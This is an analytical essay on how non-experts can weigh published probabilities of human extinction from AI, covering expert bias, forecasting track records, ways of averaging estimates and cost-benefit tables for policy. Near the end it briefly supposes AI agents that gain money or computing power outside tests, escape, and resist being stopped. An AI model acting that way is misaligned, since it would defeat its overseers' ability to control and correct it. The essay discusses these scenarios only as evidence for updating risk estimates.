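Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what a layperson should do when every expert may be biased, or when she can't tell which ones are, and suggests that we are often in this situation. Outsiders find it especially hard to see a bias that a whole field shares. Goldman gives the example of researchers who habitually overstate their evidence to attract funding.

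Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI researchers share a bias towards high estimates, because people often enter the field believing that AI can change the world and then work among others who believe it too. They accept that there are also reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they find these less persuasive and leave them out, because they put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That may be a sensible rule for making laws, but someone who only wants to know how large the risk is has to consider errors in both directions.

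### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. His example is a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on a certain day in 2130. Most people can't check it now, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to. If astronomers keep getting such predictions right, outsiders can conclude that those astronomers know something, and can also give some trust to the people they train.

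If a prediction of extinction comes true, nobody will be left to check it, so a novice has to judge forecasters by their predictions about other things. Neither camp has an impressive record. According to Prospect, some of the first AI researchers, in the 1950s, expected machines with human-like powers of thought within a couple of decades. A computer did not beat the world chess champion until 1997. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a study that examined 95 predictions of when advanced AI would arrive and could not distinguish the experts' forecasts from those of non-experts.

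More recently, people have mostly made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI. Pinker and Marcus underestimated language models, and both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI's progress in the 2022 tournament. Forecasters' accuracy in that tournament was unrelated to how much they worried about extinction. Even the report on the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in a passage that Shendruk quotes, describes signs that the researchers "are not accurate forecasters" across the survey's questions.

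### Earlier predictions of doom

Some sceptics point to another record, the long list of predicted apocalypses that never came. Shendruk notes that religions have predicted the end for thousands of years and have been wrong every time. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* finds no widespread fear during the Industrial Revolution that technology would destroy civilisation. That fear became popular only after the First World War, when people expected ever more powerful weapons to do so. Later predictions centred on nuclear war, pollution and the exhaustion of resources, overpopulation and global warming. Palladium grants that people should judge the reasoning behind each prediction separately from this pattern.

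What this record implies depends on what goes into it. A simple rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace says that after *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next prediction comes true is:

1 / (*n* + 2)

The five technological fears just listed give 1/7, or about 14%. Adding 1,000 religious prophecies lowers this to about 0.1%. Both calculations count nuclear war and global warming as failed predictions, although either could still do terrible harm.

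The main objection is survivorship, since nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction. Imagine 1,000 planets like ours, each of which faces five dangers with a 10% chance of extinction from each. About 590 of them would survive all five, and people on every one of those planets would look back on an unbroken series of false alarms. They would see the same thing if the dangers had been imaginary. (Philosophers disagree about how far survivors can treat their own survival as evidence that the risk was low.)

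This objection doesn't apply to every failed prophecy. Many were of mass starvation or social collapse, which would have left plenty of witnesses, and those didn't come true either. A prediction can also fail because people act on the warning. Fear of industrial war helped produce the League of Nations and a treaty limiting warships, though neither prevented a second world war.

The record of past predictions of doom is a fair reason to want good arguments before believing the next one. But it is very little evidence about whether people could control a superintelligence, because none of the earlier predictions depended on that.

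### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the probability estimates themselves, whoever makes them. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction from AI.

The *inductive* way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases, as an insurer does with car accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction. People have suggested comparisons with extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but these don't show whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. For the same reason, failed prophecies don't show that the risk is tiny. The lack of past cases may also make experts disagree more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* found more disagreement about risks such as misalignment, which have no historical rates to compare estimates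 with.

The *deductive* way is to calculate the probability from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids. They can estimate how often large impacts happen from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin the world's farming. AI risk has no comparable theory, because it depends on future inventions and on what governments do about them. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control AGI.

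That leaves *subjective* judgment, which could still be worth trusting if the forecaster had shown skill. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer. They also argue that skill at ordinary forecasts can't show who is right about very rare events.

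For example, they imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. He would overestimate the probability of a one-in-a-million event by a factor of 10,000. Yet if the two answered separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the better one to be 95% sure of getting the better Brier score.

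Much of that number comes from giving the forecasters different questions. A rough calculation suggests that tens of thousands of questions would be enough if they all answered the same ones. That is still far more than the 38 tournament questions that have answers so far, so the conclusion holds in practice.

Their argument that scoring pushes forecasters towards high estimates is less convincing. The logarithmic score, one common rule, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned zero probability to an event that then happens. But, as with the Brier score, nobody would be left to apply it after human extinction.

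Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in 2026 because they thought p(doom) was influencing public debate more than ever. They object to governments using p(doom) estimates to justify restrictions that burden people, since officials would have to explain the numbers to those people. In a new preface, they say they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone or oppose forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

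They are right that no one has validated these probabilities. But a government still has to decide what to do, and declining to use a number doesn't make its decision neutral. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and would halve the chance of an AI disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage. The rule is worth its cost if:

probability of disaster × ½ × $10 trillion > $10 billion

This is true whenever the probability is above 0.2%. A government that accepts these figures but rejects the rule because the danger is too remote is acting as if the probability were lower than that, even if no official states an estimate.

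Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government may reject the rule for other reasons, for instance because it has no right to limit people's freedom on such disputed grounds. They also expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk. A commenter on their blog, then called AI Snake Oil, asked how they could be confident of that if the forecasts are so unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. The commenter agreed, but thought the policies should also do some good if the risk turned out to be high.

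## How a layperson can weigh the estimates

A reader who can't tell which experts are right still has to decide how to treat the risk. She can adopt the estimate of a group she trusts, average everyone's estimates, or judge the arguments herself. She can also ask, without settling on a number, which actions make sense whether the risk is low or high. Several outsiders publicly tried to weigh the estimates in 2026, and most combined approaches.

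### Deferring to one group

Most people defer completely to the weather forecast. If the forecaster gives rain a 60% chance, so do they. Adam Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, calls someone you trust in this way an *expert*. If *H* is a claim such as "it will rain" and *P′* stands for the advisor's probabilities, the rule is:

P(*H* | the advisor has *P′*) = *P′*(*H*)

In other words, once you learn the advisor's probability, yours should be the same. But if you know something she doesn't, you should ask what she would say if she knew it too. Elga imagines that he has been secretly seeding the clouds. The forecaster, unaware of this, gives rain a 5% chance, so he should expect rain more than she does. With *X* for the extra information, the rule becomes:

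P(*H* | the advisor has *P′*) = *P′*(*H* | *X*)

The second rule suits AI better because forecasts about AI go out of date quickly. In 2022, before GPT-4 came out, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Someone who trusts their judgment should want to know what they would say today, rather than rely on the old figure.

Deferring to experts works well when they have a track record on the same kind of question. It also keeps a reader from changing her mind after every persuasive argument. But for AI, the usual tests for choosing an expert give conflicting answers, and the estimate depends heavily on which experts she chooses. AI experts in the same tournament gave 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' figure.

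Elga thinks complete deference is rarely right. If a forecaster predicted a rain of eggplants, you would conclude that she had gone mad. Many people react similarly to a forecast of a 99% chance of extinction. They may be right to, but they are then judging the claim for themselves rather than deferring to the forecaster.

Hanania generally trusts experts when they agree. He took up the question of AI after reading an article by the economist Scott Sumner on how an outsider might assess p(doom). A 2022 chart in the article shows experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100, which run from 0.1% to 100% and are spread roughly evenly on a scale where each step multiplies the figure by ten. Hanania concludes that "the field can't agree on anything", so he can't apply his rule. Averaging the estimates wouldn't settle the question either, because the result depends on which average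 he uses. If the estimates were spread exactly evenly on that scale, their median would be about 3% and their mean about 14%.

### Averaging everyone

Averaging works best when people make different mistakes that partly cancel out. In the 2022 tournament, for example, the median forecast was more accurate than most individual ones. But there are several kinds of average. Suppose five people put the chance of extinction at 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% and 99%. The median is 10%, and the mean is:

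(0.1 + 1 + 10 + 50 + 99) / 5 = 32%

A third method is the *geometric mean of odds*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 50% means odds of 1, and 99% means odds of 99. To combine the five estimates, we multiply their odds and take the fifth root:

(0.001 × 0.0101 × 0.111 × 1 × 99)^(1/5) = 0.162

Odds of 0.162 are a probability of 0.162 / 1.162, or about 14%.

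As with the survey answers, taking the mean treats everyone as equally likely to be right, while the median doesn't depend on how extreme the other answers are. Using the geometric mean of odds assumes that people with extreme estimates have correspondingly strong evidence. Moving one estimate from 0.1% to 1% then changes the result about as much as moving it from 50% to 91%, because each move multiplies the odds by about ten.

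| | Original estimates | With 99.99% instead of 99% | With 0.0001% instead of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Mean | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 14% | 29% | 4% |

The difference between the two published versions of Yampolskiy's estimate, 99% and 99.99%, is therefore enough to double the geometric mean.

An estimate of exactly zero is worse, because it makes the geometric mean zero regardless of the other estimates. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, Liron Shapira interviewed the technology commentator Prakash Narayanan (not the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan). Narayanan put his p(doom) by 2050 at "literally zero", but he also gave a 5% chance that every human body will have been discarded for silicon by then. If he replaced the most optimistic of the five people, the geometric mean would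 be 0% using his first answer and 26% using his second. Whether minds living on in silicon count as doom can't be settled with a formula. Even the definition of "extinction" varies. In the 2022 tournament, it meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, according to Astral Codex Ten.

Averaging also can't remove a mistake that everyone shares. If all five people relied on the same flawed argument that tripled their odds, the geometric mean should have been 5% instead of 14%. Asking five hundred more people who believed the same argument wouldn't help.

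The format of the question could cause such an error. A commenter under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* supposes that asking for odds instead of percentages lowers superforecasters' answers by a factor of a thousand and experts' by ten thousand. Applied to the tournament's medians, that would put superforecasters at about 1 in 260,000 and experts at about 1 in 330,000, making the experts the less worried group. These factors are hypothetical, but nobody has measured the real ones.

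### When to move towards someone else's view

Philosophers mostly study a simpler case, in which you disagree with one person who has the same evidence as you and whom you consider equally good at judging the question. They call this person an *epistemic peer*. Elga argues that you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own.

Suppose you and a friend disagree about a hundred claims and never find out who was right. If you could assume each time that you were probably right, you could conclude that your friend made most of the mistakes and that you were the better judge. Elga finds this absurd, since you would have learned nothing about either person's accuracy. A reader makes the same mistake if she decides that someone has poor judgment only because his p(doom) is 50% and hers is 2%.

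In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly argues that when you disagree with someone, you should consider the evidence itself as well as the fact that you disagree. He accepts that two equally reliable thermometers showing 68 and 72 degrees deserve equal weight. But people's opinions, he says, are responses to evidence, and one person may have responded better than the other. If your friend has made an error in her reasoning, you needn't move halfway towards her just because she is usually as careful as you.

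People who want to average conflicting estimates have to choose a method. The arithmetic mean of 2% and 20% is 11%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives about 7%.

The equal weight view also seems to require you to give up most of your convictions, because some of your peers disagree with you on almost any controversial subject. Elga calls this objection "spinelessness" but denies that his view has this consequence. The philosopher Jonathan Matheson is willing to accept the sceptical result, according to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*. Weatherson (2013) argues in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that because many philosophers reject the equal weight view, anyone who believes it should become less confident in it.

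The AI dispute is far from this simple case. Syndicate explains that everyday disagreements run for long periods among many people who haven't shared all their evidence, and that it is often unclear who is better placed to judge. A layperson also isn't usually a peer of the specialists. If she has spent ten minutes on the subject, her hunch deserves very little weight.

Still, the debate suggests that it is reasonable to decide how far you trust someone's judgment before you look at their estimate. If you trust it as much as your own, a very different estimate should change yours a lot, unless you can point to a specific mistake that you would also object to in an argument for your own side.

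In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives some weight to people who disagree with him, but less than he gives his own view. He puts a 75% chance on AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2045. He assigns the remaining 25% to later dates, partly because some smart people, such as the AI as Normal Technology team, seem to think it could take a long time.

### Judging the arguments yourself

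A reader who works through the arguments doesn't have to trust anyone's motives, and she learns which facts would change her mind. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), Liam Robins, a layperson, describes his particularly thorough attempt to do this. He took 11 claims that would each be a reason not to expect doom, such as that a misaligned superintelligence would spare us, and gave each a probability. Together they implied a p(doom) of about 37.5%. He thought this was far too high, so he reduced it to allow for biases and other things his model left out, and got 3.38%. A year later, after changes that included revising some of the 11 probabilities, his estimate was 17.42%.

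The reduction cut his odds by a factor of about 17, so his final estimate depended at least as much on how far he distrusted his own reasoning as on the reasoning itself. He deserves credit for showing both numbers, but two decimal places are unnecessary for an estimate that can rise fivefold in a year.

The economics blogger Noah Smith also raised his p(doom), partly because of AI agents. Shapira interviewed him about the increase in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* The title of an earlier episode gave Smith's figure as 0.1%, so a tenfold rise would put it at only about 1%.

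In *Will AI Kill You?*, Jesse Singal attempts something more modest, which is to clear away arguments he considers silly. He is "pretty worried" but can't give a number, and his only confident prediction is that things will soon get much weirder. One argument he rejects is that people who worry about AI are weird, which he thinks is true of many of them but irrelevant. (He says that he donates to effective altruism, a movement that many of them belong to.) He also objects to treating Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as a neutral source of reassurance, since hardly anyone has more to lose from a panic about AI. Removing bad arguments is useful, but it doesn't tell him how strong the remaining ones are.

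Gowers went further into the arguments and still didn't reach an estimate. He admits he had avoided the subject partly because he was afraid of what he might have to do. He wondered whether he could look his young grandson in the face if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of extinction within five years and didn't make a big effort to prevent it. Fear of having to act can push people towards low estimates even when they have no money at stake.

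Gowers agreed to join the scientific advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in mathematics, announced in September 2026. Gowers says he joined because he doesn't know how worried to be and wants more people to think about it.

### Leaving the number open

Bengio advised Canadian politicians that governments should invest in finding out more and make sure they avoid the catastrophic cases, whichever future is coming (openparliament.ca).

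This approach works best when people can agree on what to do without agreeing on the odds. It also directs attention to how things might go wrong, which a single probability leaves out. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) retells a story about planners at a maker of mainframe computers, who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. They didn't think seriously about whether that power would come from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles, so they wouldn't have known what to build even if their forecast had been perfect. In the same way, a government can't tell from a p(doom) of 10% whether to worry more about an engineered disease or an economy that no longer needs people.

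People can reject the numbers and still take the danger seriously. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* calls probabilities of extinction "bullshitting and spitballing", but it doesn't dismiss the warnings, pointing out that developers are rapidly improving a technology that often does things they didn't intend.

Someone who starts with "I don't know" risks gradually sliding into "probably nothing". A commenter on Astral Codex Ten complains about people whose attitude is "Unless you can convince me there's risk I'm going to assume it's zero". Someone could just as easily assume disaster until she has proof of safety. Neither person has left the probability open, and some decisions can't be made without assuming one.

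### Which decisions depend on the number

Suppose that a catastrophe would cost humanity 100 points. A safety measure costs *c* points and removes a share *r* of the risk. If the probability of catastrophe without the measure is *p*, the expected gain from adopting it is:

100 × *p* × *r* − *c*

The table applies this to three measures, each considered on its own. All the costs and effects are invented.

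| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Gain if *p* is 1% | Gain if *p* is 10% | Gain if *p* is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing and secure laboratories | 0.01 | 10% | +0.09 | +0.99 | +4.99 |
| Slowing development for several years | 1 | 25% | −0.75 | +1.5 | +11.5 |
| Banning it indefinitely | 20 | 80% | −19.2 | −12 | +20 |

Testing is worthwhile in all three cases, so people with very different estimates could support it. Slowing development makes sense only if the risk is above 4%, and a ban only if it is above 25%. A commenter on Hanania's article argues that policy should be very similar whether the chance is 2% or 17%. With these figures, the decisions on testing and a ban would be the same at either chance, but slowing development would make sense only at 17%.

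The other columns matter as much as *p*. If developers in other countries carried on, so that a slowdown removed only 5% of the risk, it would be worthwhile only if *p* were above 20%. Two people who both put the risk at 10% could therefore disagree about a slowdown only because they disagree about whether those countries would join in.

### The objection from tiny probabilities

This kind of calculation can seem to justify anything. Suppose a stranger says he will kill everyone on Earth unless you pay him $100. Even if you think there is only a one in a billion chance that he can and would do it, the expected loss from refusing is eight lives. If you also count everyone who might live in the future, a much smaller probability would seem to justify paying. Nobody should make decisions this way, and critics say governments would be doing so if they acted on arguments about AI extinction.

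The usual reply is that the stated probabilities are not tiny. People wear seat belts because of a risk far below 1% on any one journey, and even the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 260. The reply does not apply to an estimate like Thorstad's 1 in 5 million, which is tiny, but few of the published estimates are nearly that low.

The reply also assumes that the stated figures mean something. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether you would believe them if they gave an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. You would ask for their evidence first. *The basic argument for AI safety* claims that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. A critic answers that superintelligence is very unlikely to arrive in any particular decade.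 That would be a good answer about a decade chosen at random, but in this one AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors. Even so, the 1% is only the chance of superintelligence, and the chance of extinction needs a separate estimate.

A decision depends on how much an action would change a risk, and that change can be tiny even when the risk is large. Gowers writes that if mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That is right if he means a tenth of a percentage point. But it is hard to know whether one institute would achieve that reduction or a millionth of it, and a p(doom) of 10% doesn't help to answer this.

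### The costs of being wrong

The same arithmetic applies to delay. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent one death in ten, six million people would die each year that it was delayed who could have been saved. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.07 percentage points to make up for those deaths. If the risk is 10%, a well-spent year could plausibly do that, but if the risk is 0.1%, the delay would have to remove most of it.

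Another comment on Hanania's article says the largest benefits and dangers come from the same machines, since an AI clever enough to cure every disease is also more likely to be able to kill us. If so, someone who doubts that such AI will arrive should lower her estimates of both the benefits and the dangers.

Restrictions also burden some people more than others. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor write that limiting open releases of AI models would hurt the people and companies who benefit from those releases (AI as Normal Technology).

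Emergency rules could do more lasting damage. Allowing only a few licensed companies or one government project to build the strongest AI might reduce the danger of misaligned AI but increase the danger of permanent rule by a small group. In the table, a ban does 20 points of harm. Suppose 15 of those points are for lost cures and economic growth, and 5 are for a 10% chance that the officials enforcing the ban never give up their powers, an outcome half as bad as the catastrophe. If that chance were 50% instead, the ban would do 40 points of harm and would be justified only if the risk of catastrophe were above 50%. An expiry date and independent courts would help, but officials who control the most powerful AI might be able to ignore both.

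### Questions for the next estimate

New estimates will keep appearing, and a reader can learn a lot about one from a few questions:

- **What would happen, and by when?** Shendruk shortens Hubinger's ten years much as the L.A. Times did, by giving 2030 as the deadline.
- **What does it assume people will do?** As another comment on Hanania's article points out, some optimistic forecasters may expect governments to restrict AI. Their low estimates are then no argument against restrictions.
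- **Where did the number come from?** It could be a calculation, a guess or an echo of somebody else's estimate.
- **What was the person's estimate a year ago, and what changed it?**
- **What is the forecast for?** Harford says that people also make predictions as small talk, to get attention or to improve their reputations. He tells of an astrologer who learned that King Louis XI might execute him and predicted that he would die three days before the king.

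It also helps to decide in advance what evidence would change your mind. If an AI agent gained money or computing power outside any test and was hard to stop, that would be a reason to raise your estimate of the chance of takeover. If agents became much more capable over several years and this didn't happen, that would be a reason to lower it. It would also be encouraging if developers correctly predicted how a far more capable model would behave using methods tested on weaker ones, since Yudkowsky and Soares expect such methods to fail. If AI completed long research projects without help, that would be a reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but only weak evidence about whether people could control it.

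Smaller disasters may also help test the estimates. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Philip Tetlock in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of losses from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of humanity. They put the chance that AI kills around a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Nobody can check the largest forecasts for a long time, but if smaller losses happen much more often than predicted, the larger estimates are probably too low as well.

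Suppose a reader starts at 10%. She thinks that if AI is heading for catastrophe, there is a 60% chance that an agent will escape and resist being stopped by the end of 2028, and that otherwise the chance is 20%. If it happens, her estimate should rise to:

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 25%

If it doesn't happen, her estimate should fall to about 5%. She should write down both numbers now, because people can explain almost any event afterwards to suit their views. Part of Smith's interview with Shapira, for instance, is about why incidents of rogue AI *lower* p(doom).
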